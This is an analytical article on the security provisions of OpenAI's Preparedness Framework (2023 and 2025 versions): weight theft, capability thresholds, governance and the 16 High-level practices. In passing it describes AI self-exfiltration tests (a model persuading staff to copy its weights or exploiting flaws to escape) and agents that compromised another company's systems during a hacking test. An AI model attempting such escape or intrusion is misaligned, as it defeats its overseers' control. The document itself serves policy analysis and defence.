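# Security requirements in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

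## What the framework is and why it covers security

The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy under which OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, tests its AI models for capabilities that could help cause mass harm and takes set precautions once a model has them. The current text is the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Many of the precautions limit what users can get a model to do. Others are ordinary corporate security measures, which limit who can enter the company's systems and especially who can reach the files that make up the model.

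### Model weights and how someone could steal them

Those files hold the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to improve its performance. Producing them takes an enormous amount of computing, but they can be copied like any other very large file, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI does not release the weights for most of its models. Instead, it runs the models on computers it controls and sends customers only the answers to their requests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document on legal compliance, lists weights first among the company's critical assets, ahead of training data and customer data.

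Exfiltration is the unauthorised copying of weights or other secrets. An outside attacker might break into the network where the weights are stored, perhaps through a supplier's software. An employee with legitimate access might copy them for money, under threat, or after being tricked. The model itself might also copy them, and OpenAI's 2023 framework sketched two tests of that possibility. In one, the model tries to persuade employees to copy weights to a new location. In the other, it tries to break through the defences around its own weights, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the software that runs it. Both were template entries without results, and they probably seemed rather speculative in 2023. They seem less speculative now. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) briefly describes how AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident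 required some of the skills needed to steal weights, though it was not a theft of weights.

Theft matters so much because most other safeguards work only while OpenAI runs the model. The company can screen requests, block answers, watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations and ban accounts. It can do none of this when a thief runs a copy on private hardware. Refusals are a partial exception because they are trained into the weights, so a stolen copy keeps them. But a thief can train the model further until it stops refusing. The 2025 framework takes this into account, so OpenAI tests a version of each model that almost never refuses. For a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release, the framework's example of extra testing is to retrain the model as an outsider could. OpenAI also cannot update a stolen copy, so if it discovers a new dangerous ability after the theft, it cannot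 fix the thief's version.

In 2023 OpenAI distinguished measures against the risks of someone possessing a frontier model, which it called "containment", from measures against the risks of someone actively using one. It also wanted to limit access to "algorithmic secrets", the know-how that could help a rival build a comparable model without stealing the original.

Running a frontier model takes specialised hardware, which limits who could use stolen weights, although a thief could publish or sell them. Who would want to steal the weights also depends on what the model can do. In a worked example from 2023, OpenAI imagined a model with dangerous powers of persuasion and concluded that the likely thieves would include foreign disinformation groups.

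### What OpenAI measures

No law required OpenAI to write the framework. The company presented it in 2023 as one way to meet safety promises it had made that July, and OpenAI (2025) still listed it in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decisions under the framework. The company can revise the text and has reserved the right to relax its safeguards, on stated conditions, if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

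The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. If criminals used a stolen model to help extort money from a single hospital, the harm would fall far short of that threshold. OpenAI addresses lesser harms through its other safety work.

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which capabilities to track. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, as defined above, and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools available around 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI calls the capability areas that meet all five criteria Tracked Categories. Since 2025 there have been three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity,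 and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI research.

The 2023 list consisted of cybersecurity, a combined category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, persuasion, and "model autonomy". In 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a watch list of Research Categories. It also split up autonomy and dropped a criterion that bears directly on theft. In 2023 a model counted as Critical for autonomy if it could "self-exfiltrate under current prevailing security", that is, copy itself out past whatever defences OpenAI had at the time. None of the 2025 thresholds covers self-exfiltration by name. The closest category is a Research Category for models that can survive and replicate on their own, for which OpenAI has set no High or Critical threshold.

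Each Tracked Category has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's announcement of the framework's second version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones.

Cybersecurity illustrates the difference between High and Critical capability. A model has High capability if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale, for example by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in real operations. Such attacks already happen, and the model makes them cheaper and more common. A model has Critical capability if, without human help, it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's makers don't yet know about and so haven't fixed) of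 every severity in many well-defended critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise a new attack strategy and carry it out against hardened targets, given only a general goal.

The 2023 wording for Critical was harder to satisfy because it required zero-day exploits "across all software projects". Few imaginable systems could do that if the phrase is read literally. OpenAI changed the wording to "many hardened real-world critical systems", a threshold that a real model could cross, and a model crossed it in 2026.

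In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create something as dangerous as a new agent in the most serious class recognised by US health authorities, or if it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. For self-improvement, a model reaches High if it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

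For a model with High capability, OpenAI must have suitable security during development and safeguards in place before release. For a model with Critical capability, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

### Three kinds of protection

OpenAI sorts its protections by where the danger comes from.

Safeguards against malicious users are meant to stop people with ordinary access from using the model to do harm. OpenAI can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor requests and answers automatically, and check customers' identities before giving them access to the riskier functions.

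A misaligned model pursues goals that neither its developer nor its user intended. Possible safeguards include a second AI that monitors the model's actions, required human approval for certain steps, and a closed environment (a "sandbox") with no internet access.

Security controls protect model weights, systems and secrets from unauthorized people and from insiders who abuse their access. Typical controls include encryption and strict limits on staff access.

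Success with one kind of safeguard implies little about the others. An intruder with a stolen staff login could still copy the weights of a model that refuses every harmful prompt, because the theft doesn't require typing a request. Perfect encryption also does nothing to stop a paying customer who has found a way around the refusals.

Security controls are the only safeguards that OpenAI requires at High capability in all three Tracked Categories. For biology and chemistry, it also requires safeguards against misuse. For cybersecurity, it adds misuse safeguards and, when it uses the model internally on a large scale, safeguards against misalignment. For self-improvement, it requires only security controls. OpenAI reasons that a model at this level may be the first sign that AI research is accelerating, and that the large investments it would need at the Critical level, including those in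 security, should be well advanced by then.

The meaning of "security" has since become less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes security measures as those that "limit what AI systems can access or affect", and its examples are mostly sandboxes and network barriers around a model in training. The 2025 framework had instead listed sandboxing among the safeguards against a misaligned model. Some measures serve both purposes, since a well-divided network hinders thieves as well as a model trying to escape. But containing a model and preventing its theft are separate goals, and a company can make progress on one without the other. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as the two pathways to severe cyber harm that it had to cover. It did not list stolen weights as a separate pathway,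 although its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) had included stronger weight protection and encryption among the company's first steps a few weeks earlier.

### Documents and dates

- **18 December 2023.** OpenAI publishes the first version of the framework, marked "Beta". Its security clause has the heading "Asset Protection".
- **15 April 2025.** Version 2 replaces it, with an appendix of security practices for models with High capability.
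- **May 2026.** OpenAI issues the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how it complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In its announcement OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.
- **7 August 2026.** The company announces that it cannot rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it has not yet released.
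- **18 August 2026.** OpenAI reports that it has slowed the training of its newest models, and says that it will "evolve" the framework.
- **1 to 3 September 2026.** It designates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and two days later releases it, as described in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

In its August announcement, OpenAI said it wanted a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the current text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, went further, reporting that the company was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI gave no date for a new version, and none appears to have come out by early December 2026. The posts on its *Safety* news page from early October to 9 November include a revised Model Spec (the company's description of how its models should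 behave) and additions to its safety reports on particular models, but no new framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is an overview of safeguards from training to release. Version 2 therefore still governs models that have reached the Critical level, although OpenAI wrote it when it had no such models and expected to update it before it had any.

### What an outsider could check

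The main question about these security requirements is whether they set levels that someone outside OpenAI could check or commit OpenAI to good security only in general terms. A checkable requirement might specify a measure that is either present or absent, a test with a pass mark, or the kind of attacker that the defences should stop. The research institute RAND defines its five levels of protection for model weights by the kind of attacker.

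In the 2023 version, OpenAI promised in mostly general terms to harden its security "in a way that is designed to prevent" thieves from bypassing its safeguards, and made its own Security team responsible for both implementing and assessing the measures. The 2025 version is longer and more concrete, at least for High capability. It sets no security standard for Critical capability, but OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified one.

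## What triggers the security requirements, and who decides

In both versions of the framework, a model's capability triggers the security requirements, and OpenAI assesses that capability with the safety measures switched off. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI changed which capabilities count and how early it must act.

### The 2023 trigger

In 2023 OpenAI planned to score each model twice in every risk category, once without safety measures (the pre-mitigation score) and once with them in place (the post-mitigation score). Each score would be low, medium, high or critical. To find the worst case they could produce for the pre-mitigation score, testers would write prompts tailored to the task and train versions of the model specifically for the misuse in question. They would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the model's effective compute (roughly, computing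 power adjusted for better methods) more than doubled.

The security clause applied if a model reached at least high pre-mitigation risk in any category, or if OpenAI forecast that it would. OpenAI then had to harden its security by the time the model reached that level. It acknowledged that hardening takes time and promised to research capability trends to give itself enough warning. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, staff discover a better prompting technique and project that a model will reach critical cyber risk within six months, when its training ends. The forecast alone requires OpenAI to stop training until it has measures that would keep the risk at high. OpenAI must also add security against any new kinds of thieves the stronger model would attract.

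OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation score was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. Security requirements depended on the pre-mitigation score, because someone who steals the weights escapes OpenAI's monitoring and can train away the refusals. Suppose a model scored high for cybersecurity before mitigations and medium after OpenAI added refusals and monitoring. OpenAI could release it, but anyone who copied the weights could recover the high-risk version. If security requirements had depended on the post-mitigation score, effective refusals would have justified weaker protection of the weights.

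### The 2025 trigger

In 2025, OpenAI stopped scoring models a second time with their safeguards on, calling it a "flawed approach" to rerun capability tests this way. It also dropped the low and medium levels. The company now decides whether a model has crossed the High or Critical threshold, and judges the safeguards separately. Because it still tests a version that almost never refuses, refusal training cannot remove the security requirement by lowering the model's rating.

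The framework's main table pairs each threshold with the protections that OpenAI requires. At High capability the entries are these:

| Tracked Category | Security controls | Other safeguards, and when OpenAI must have them |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High standard | Against misuse, before external deployment |
| Cybersecurity | High standard | Against misuse, for external deployment; against misalignment, for large-scale internal deployment |
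| AI self-improvement | High standard | None listed |

At Critical capability the duty to halt development applies in all three categories.

The "none listed" for self-improvement may have one exception. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI suggests it could require a report on safeguards against misalignment for models that can carry out long tasks without human direction and have High capability in any Tracked Category. A model that is High only for self-improvement might need that report as well. Otherwise, security is the only requirement. This seems reasonable for a model whose main use is to speed up AI research, since a rival that stole it could use it to speed up its own research.

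OpenAI also changed some of the High thresholds, and therefore when security becomes mandatory. In 2023, a model reached high in cybersecurity if it could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets, such as an attack that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner. The 2025 threshold refers only to "reasonably hardened" targets and "operationally relevant" flaws, so a weaker model can cross it. The biology threshold became harder to reach in some respects. In 2023, a model was rated high if it helped an expert create any new kind of threat, even a weak one. The 2025 High threshold covers only help to novices with known threats, and help to experts counts only at Critical, for highly dangerous new agents.

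In practice, triggering the requirements also takes less evidence than the word "crossed" suggests. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Some of its tests can show that a model is below a threshold but not that it has reached one. The company applied the same caution to Astra on 7 August 2026, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model was Critical.

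### Capabilities that no longer count

The 2023 rules would have required hardened security for a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", but since 2025 no level of persuasive ability has triggered that requirement. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The company said that persuasion does not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems need a response from society as a whole. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that no such response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, which could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

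The more immediate problem for security is that most of the measures OpenAI put in the category's place don't address stolen models. Its announcement listed rules on model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. The restrictions and investigations work only on people who use OpenAI's service, so they wouldn't stop a disinformation group, the kind of thief OpenAI had imagined in 2023, from running a stolen copy. Manipulation returned as a risk category in the Frontier Governance Framework in 2026, but OpenAI called its approach exploratory and favoured monitoring after deployment, which has the same limitation.

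In 2023, a model was rated high if it enabled someone with basic training to create a nuclear or radiological threat. The 2025 framework also drops this trigger. In its place, OpenAI promises to "heighten safeguards" in consultation with the US government, but sets no new threshold and does not mention the High security standard. It argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that access to fissile material remains a large obstacle.

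The practical loss is probably small for OpenAI's strongest models. A High rating in any one category is enough to require the High security standard for the whole model, and OpenAI has treated models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. The gap would matter for a specialised model that was unusually persuasive but unremarkable at hacking, biology and AI research.

### During development or only at release?

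The 2025 framework is unclear about when security controls must be in place. Section 2.2 calls for safeguards before deployment and for "appropriate security controls as [the models] are developed". But Appendix C.3, which contains the High security standard, opens by describing security as essential against risks "associated with the deployment" of High models.

The difference matters most for a model that OpenAI has trained but not released, because its weights can be stolen as soon as the first checkpoint (a copy saved during training) exists. If section 2.2 governs, OpenAI must protect the model to the High standard through training, testing and storage, even if it later cancels the release. If the duty begins at deployment, OpenAI could keep a High model under weaker security for months and comply on launch day. Heavy internal use might trigger the duty before launch, because the framework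 counts some agents that only OpenAI's staff use as deployments.

Section 2.2 is the better guide to when security controls are due because it is the only passage that says so directly, whereas the opening of Appendix C.3 explains why they are useful. The main table supports this reading, since it ties misuse and misalignment safeguards to kinds of deployment but attaches no such condition to security. However, in its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI summarised its duties as safeguards before deployment at High capability and during development at Critical. That summary does not mention that High models need any security before release.

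Even on the stricter reading, OpenAI has to find out that a model is High before it can act. The framework's tests apply mainly to planned deployments. OpenAI will test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release, but it sets no schedule comparable to the 2023 rule about doubled compute. The duty to act on forecasts is also weaker than in 2023, when OpenAI had to finish hardening its security by the time a model reached high. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI "will start to work on safeguards" once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, with no deadline for finishing.

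OpenAI has since put more weight on the period before release. In August 2026, it wrote that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had rated High in cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is also introducing security safeguards earlier in development. These steps concern what a model can do inside OpenAI's systems more than who can copy its weights. OpenAI announced stronger weight protection on 7 August because Astra might be Critical, a level at which the framework plainly requires protection during development. Neither announcement settles what protection OpenAI must give an unreleased model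 that is only High.

### From test results to a decision

The decision begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a result that would suggest a model has reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of OpenAI's own safety leaders. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial or an attempt by outside experts to draw out the dangerous ability. It bases its decision on all the evidence, not on a test score alone.

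A Safeguards Report then lists the ways severe harm could come about and matches each with security controls and other safeguards. It also describes how well those measures work, how much risk remains, and where the information is weak. For the other safeguards, OpenAI says it will choose how to measure each one and how effective it must be. The method for security controls is "similar", but focused on the ways an attacker might get in. The framework gives no example of a required level of effectiveness for security, so an outsider can't tell what result would count as a failure.

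The SAG reads both reports and can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or call for stronger protections or a more limited release. In each case it judges whether the safeguards are sufficient for a proposed deployment. This suits misuse safeguards, which have to work once customers have access, but is a poor fit for security, because a model can need protection long before anyone proposes to deploy it. The framework sets out no equivalent decision on whether the model's weights are safe enough in the meantime.

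The SAG only advises OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate), which makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. Leadership appoints the SAG's chair, and appoints its members for one-year terms. It can also decide without the SAG, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions.

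The decision process was much the same in 2023, but it included a few more fixed duties. A Preparedness team had to send a monthly report to the SAG, OpenAI's leadership and the board. OpenAI also promised to give the board relevant documents without being asked, and planned to consult it on appointments to the SAG. The 2025 text contains none of these commitments, so although the board can still overrule decisions, it depends more on finding out for itself when it should.

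Under either version of the framework, outsiders can contribute evidence but cannot block a decision. Under the 2025 version, employees can request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, and can report suspected violations. OpenAI also promises to publish information about the safeguards on models above the High threshold, redacted where it thinks necessary.

### When a rival has weaker safeguards

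The marginal-risk clause, new in 2025, allows OpenAI to reduce its own requirements because of what another company has done. The reasoning is that if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere with few protections, OpenAI's restrictions prevent less harm than they otherwise would. The company must first rigorously confirm that another developer has developed or released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that capability area, on three conditions:

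- OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

Whether "safeguards" here includes security controls is unclear. In section 4.4, OpenAI writes of "additional safeguards (safety and security controls)", which makes security a kind of safeguard. The main table also puts security controls in a column of safeguard guidelines. But in the same table and in its description of the Safeguards Report, OpenAI refers to "safeguards and security controls" as if they were separate. The marginal-risk clause doesn't exclude security, so OpenAI could probably apply the clause to security without contradicting the text.

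The argument for the clause is weaker for security than for refusals. If a rival sells access to a model that helps with hacking but guards its weights well, customers can already buy that help, so a refusal from OpenAI's model achieves less. The rival can still ban a customer or fix the model later. Nobody can do either to a stolen copy of OpenAI's model, so weaker security would add a new danger, and the first condition ought to rule out weakening it. The third condition is also hard to apply, because companies keep the details of their security private and OpenAI would have to show that its own was better without helping an attacker.

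The SAG also routinely considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not attach the three conditions to that judgement. The SAG could therefore accept somewhat weaker protection because a rival's model is already available, and OpenAI would not have to announce the adjustment.

OpenAI did not invoke the marginal-risk clause in its August and September 2026 posts on Astra, but several outside reviewers have criticised the clause.

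### One model under both versions

Under both versions of the framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it can take a detailed plan and break into a well-defended company network on its own, finding and exploiting valuable flaws along the way. In a hypothetical case, OpenAI forecasts in January that a model will become this capable, the model does so in April while still in training, and OpenAI plans to release it in September.

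Under the 2023 version, the January forecast triggers the security requirement, and OpenAI must have hardened its security by April. Training can continue as long as the post-mitigation score stays at high or below. Over the summer, OpenAI adds refusals and monitoring that bring this score down to medium, so it may release the model in September. The security requirement still applies because the pre-mitigation score is still high. It would apply even if OpenAI cancelled the launch, since the security clause does not depend on release.

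Under the 2025 version, OpenAI must start work on safeguards in January but has no deadline for finishing them. It learns in April that the model has High capability only if it has chosen to test a checkpoint. If it has, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) agrees with the result, the High security standard applies from then on under section 2.2. If the duty instead starts with deployment, OpenAI can keep the model on its servers through the spring without meeting that standard.

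In June several hundred engineers begin using the model to write code. This probably counts as large-scale internal deployment, although OpenAI doesn't define the term. If so, the company needs safeguards against misalignment. The High security standard would now apply on either reading. Safeguards against misuse can wait until September, when the SAG advises on the release and the leadership decides. But if OpenAI had limited the model to a small research team and then canceled the launch, the deployment reading might never have required High security.

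Suppose that in August a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model. OpenAI could argue that theft of its own model would add little danger, and invoke the marginal-risk clause to relax its security. It would have to announce this and remain more protective than the rival, but almost any security is more protective than publishing the weights. The only serious constraint left would be the requirement that OpenAI itself judge that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

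## What OpenAI must do at High capability

When a model reaches High capability, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to follow 16 security practices. A well-run bank or cloud company would follow most of them anyway. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI set itself a goal, suggested three ways to reach it, and left the rest to its security staff.

### Asset Protection in 2023

OpenAI's 2023 promise to prevent theft is firmer in some sentences than in others. In the introduction, OpenAI says it will tailor security "to prevent model exfiltration", a promise that the theft of a high-risk model would have broken. The "Asset Protection" clause requires only security "designed to prevent" thieves from bypassing the safeguards. The definition that follows requires network and computing controls "designed to help prevent" it, which OpenAI could perhaps have had in place even if a model had been stolen.

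OpenAI then named three measures that this "might require":

- immediately restricting access to a short list of named people, with a strict approval process, and limiting who can reach critical know-how such as weights and algorithmic secrets
- running the model only in restricted environments, with technical controls strong enough to moderate its capabilities
- giving information security controls a higher priority

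The list of names is the easiest of these to check, because an auditor could count the people on it and compare it with the access logs. Restricted environments would rule out publishing a model's weights, since OpenAI couldn't then control where the model runs. Giving security a higher priority means very little, because a company can do that without changing any controls. Because of the word "might", OpenAI could have skipped all three measures and still complied, provided its Security team was satisfied.

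Letting that team assess its own controls is practical because few people outside it would know OpenAI's systems well enough to find the gaps. But a team that assesses its own work has an incentive to approve it, especially if failing it could delay an important model.

In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised that independent auditors would review its risk evaluations and the "corresponding mitigations". It counted containment among its mitigations, so the audits could have covered security. But in both of the framework's worked scenarios, the auditors confirm only the model's risk score after mitigation, and OpenAI adds that this assumes it can find qualified auditors.

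### Matching the defences to the thief

The two scenarios also contain the 2023 framework's most specific idea about security, that defences should depend on who is likely to want the model. In the first, about a highly persuasive model, OpenAI must prevent exfiltration "by relevant actors", such as foreign disinformation groups. In the second, about a forecast of critical cyber risk, the potential thieves are "all newly relevant actors", whom the framework doesn't name.

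Identifying a likely thief lets a security team test its defences against that thief's methods. In a note on its cybersecurity levels, OpenAI describes Russian disinformation groups as low-level attackers who buy their tools, send phishing messages and rely on known methods. Combining that note with the first scenario gives a rough specification: the weights of a highly persuasive model should be safe from a group that can trick employees and exploit published flaws, but doesn't discover new ones. A red team (people who attack a system in order to test it) could try to reach the weights using only those methods. OpenAI didn't make this connection itself or say which measures would keep such a group out.

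The phrase "newly relevant" also implies that security would have to improve between High and Critical capability, because more dangerous models attract more capable thieves. OpenAI nevertheless wrote a single clause for both levels.

One weakness of this approach is that the thief may not be the user. A skilled criminal gang with no interest in propaganda could steal the persuasive model and sell it to a disinformation group. Defences built to keep out only the disinformation group would be too weak to stop the gang.

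The first scenario also shows how easily OpenAI could have missed its own deadline for hardening security. The model has already finished training when the monthly report raises its score to high, and the teams make sure that the security measures are in place only after that. Unless OpenAI had expected the result, the weights would have had weaker protection until then.

### The 16 practices of 2025

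In 2025 OpenAI replaced the three suggestions with Appendix C.3, which lists 16 practices in six groups. The appendix uses some standard security industry terms. Zero trust means a system checks every request for access, including requests from inside the company's network. Least privilege means each person gets only the access their job requires. Multi-factor authentication requires more than a password to log in, and multi-party approval prevents anyone from taking a sensitive step alone.

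In the table below, a practice is testable if its wording includes a number or names a measure that is clearly either in place or not. Ordinary security means what a large company with a competent security department would do to protect customer data. Both columns involve some judgement.

| Group | Practice | What OpenAI must do | Testable? | Beyond ordinary security? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling and risk management | Threat models | Identify threats from inside and outside the company, and map the routes to a frontier model | Partly: the documents exist or they don't | Slightly: they must cover access to frontier models |
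| | Review | Update threat models, policies and controls as threats change | No: only "regularly" | No |
| | Validation | Use the threat models to place controls, assess those controls, and report to leadership | Partly: reports must reach leadership, at no set interval | No |
| Defence in depth | Layered architecture | Combine overlapping barriers, including data centre security, divided networks, isolated workloads and encryption | Partly: each barrier is present or absent, but OpenAI doesn't say what it must cover | No |
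| | Zero trust | Apply zero trust principles, with hardware-backed security and modern authentication for critical resources | Partly: the hardware is present or absent | No |
| Access management | Least privilege | Limit access by job and need, audit it, and put strong multi-factor authentication on models | Partly: authentication is checkable, "strictly limited" is not | Slightly: it singles out High models |
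| | Identity and devices | Make employees use multi-factor authentication and managed devices, and log their access | Yes | No |
| Secure development and supply chain | Development | Analyse code automatically, hold security reviews and run penetration tests (authorised break-ins) | Partly: no frequency | No |
| | Change management | Approve, test and record system changes, with multi-party approval for critical infrastructure | Yes | No |
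| | Supply chain | Buy from reputable sources, and keep vetting suppliers and software libraries | No: no criteria | No |
| Operational security | Monitoring and response | Watch security logs continuously, with staff on call at all hours | Yes: "24x7" | No |
| | Known flaws | Fix them through "consistent patching" | No: no deadline | No |
| | Adversarial testing | Send red teams against corporate, research and product systems, and run bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) | Partly: the bounty programme exists or it doesn't | No |
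| Auditing and transparency | Independent audits | Have third parties validate the controls | Partly: no interval and no required standard | No |
| | Transparency | Share findings and fixes internally, and summarise them publicly | Yes: a public summary exists or it doesn't | Somewhat: companies often keep such findings confidential |
| | Governance | Have management oversee the security programme | No | No |

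Only four of the practices are clearly testable, and only one contains a number. OpenAI must have security staff on call around the clock, but they only have to respond "rapidly". The list uses the word "regularly" four times without giving an interval. It sets no deadline for patching a known flaw and no limit on how many people can access a model. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the appendix as mostly principles and themes.

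The list is also vague about what it protects, and the words "weights" and "exfiltration" don't appear in it. The practices should protect the weights along with everything else, but none requires OpenAI to encrypt the weights in particular or to prevent an employee acting alone from copying them. OpenAI explicitly requires multi-party approval only for changes to critical infrastructure. For access to models, it writes that it "may require additional approvals".

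OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is more specific. It says OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, and it lists multi-party approval and detailed logging among the controls on access to them. OpenAI also restricts outgoing connections by default where models run, which makes it harder to send out very large files such as model weights. But OpenAI presents these measures as examples of its current practice and doesn't tie them to High capability, so they don't show what the High security standard requires.

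### What the list leaves open

A hypothetical attack shows how much depends on details that OpenAI decides for itself. Suppose a criminal group tricks an engineer into revealing a password. If OpenAI follows Appendix C.3, the group can't log in with the password alone, because logging in also requires another proof of identity and a managed device. So the group takes control of the engineer's laptop and waits for them to log in.

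Under least privilege, the engineer's account should have access to the weights only if the engineer's job requires it, but OpenAI decides how many jobs do, and that could be 20 or 2,000. Encryption may not help much here, since a system that decrypts files for a legitimate user will also decrypt them for someone controlling that user's laptop. If OpenAI has chosen to require a second person's approval, that would probably stop the copying. Otherwise, the on-call staff might notice an unusual transfer in the logs, but whether they stop it in time depends on how fast they react and how fast the file can leave the network.

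Two companies could therefore follow all 16 practices, and an attack that fails at one could succeed at the other. The short list of named people that OpenAI suggested in 2023 would have settled one of these details if it had been compulsory.

References to outside standards don't settle the rest. OpenAI writes that its practices "align with" four of them:

- ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security
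- SOC 2, a type of audit report on how a service company protects data
- NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls
- FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies

Claiming to align with a standard is weaker than claiming to be certified under it. ISO 27001 and SOC 2 also let a company choose many of its controls based on its own view of the risks, so passing an audit is better evidence that the company's security programme is well organised than that it would stop a particular thief. The two American government schemes set different controls for systems of low, moderate and high sensitivity, and OpenAI doesn't say which level it means. It also mentions newer standards written specifically for AI, but says only that they "may" provide further guidance.

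### Whether the list is binding

OpenAI introduces the practices with an unqualified sentence: "We will require the following practices for High capability models." The framework's main table also requires security controls "meeting High standard (Appendix C.3)". But Appendix C is titled "Illustrative safeguards, controls, and efficacy assessments", and OpenAI warns at the start that the safeguards are not a "definitive or comprehensive list" of what it will apply to a given launch. Section 4.1 has a similar disclaimer, and even the main table puts its requirements in a column of "guidelines".

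These disclaimers probably don't cover security. If they did, OpenAI could leave out a practice for a particular model without breaking its own rules. For misuse and misalignment, the appendix lists "possible examples" of safeguards that OpenAI "could consider". For security, OpenAI wrote "will require", most likely because it meant something stronger. The disclaimers are also about individual launches, whereas on-call staff and supplier checks serve the whole company. And a list can be incomplete but still compulsory, if OpenAI means that it will do at least these things.

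Most plausibly, all 16 practices are compulsory, and OpenAI decides how to carry out each one. The main evidence against this reading is the appendix's title. "Controls" is OpenAI's usual word for security measures, so the title's "illustrative" seems to describe them too.

For many of the practices, it hardly matters whether the framework requires them or only lists them as examples, because nobody could show that OpenAI had failed to do something like "embrace" zero trust principles. The question matters more for measures whose absence would be clear. If OpenAI never published a summary of its audit findings, a critic could call that a breach, and OpenAI could answer that the list was illustrative. The framework doesn't assign anyone outside the company to settle such a dispute.

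### Tiers or general commitments?

OpenAI names two security standards, High and Critical, but has written only the High standard. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI said that its two capability thresholds "map to specific operational commitments". That is a fair description of the duty to halt development at Critical, but it is less accurate for security at High, where most of the commitments are general.

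OpenAI doesn't specify what security applies to models below High capability. It writes that access must be strictly limited "for all models, especially those presenting High capabilities", and describes its security practices in the present tense, as already in place. An outsider therefore can't tell what changes when a model reaches High. If OpenAI already follows these practices for every model, that is good for the security of weaker models, but reaching High may add little or no protection.

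OpenAI sets no pass mark for security, although it offers some starting points for other safeguards. For misuse, it suggests measuring how many resources a red team needs to get past a model's refusals, or how long OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered way around them. For misaligned models, it suggests "canary evaluations", which test whether a model can get past simpler and weaker versions of OpenAI's security controls. If it can't, that is some evidence that the real controls will stop it. OpenAI could test its protection against theft in a similar way, for instance by giving a red team a fixed budget and several months to try to reach the weights.

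OpenAI also doesn't say which attackers the High standard should stop. It refers to "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from a person blackmailing a contractor to a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI could be clearer without adding much text. For example, the *Safety Security Framework*, an example policy from the AI evaluation group METR, calls for at least the third of RAND's five security levels.

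The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to keep threat models, which presumably cover who might attack and how. OpenAI also chooses security controls by much the same method as other safeguards, so it may well have specified which attackers it is defending against and set pass marks in internal documents. By August 2026 OpenAI was applying "the strictest level of security safeguards" to work involving Astra, which suggests it has several levels in practice, though it didn't define the others.

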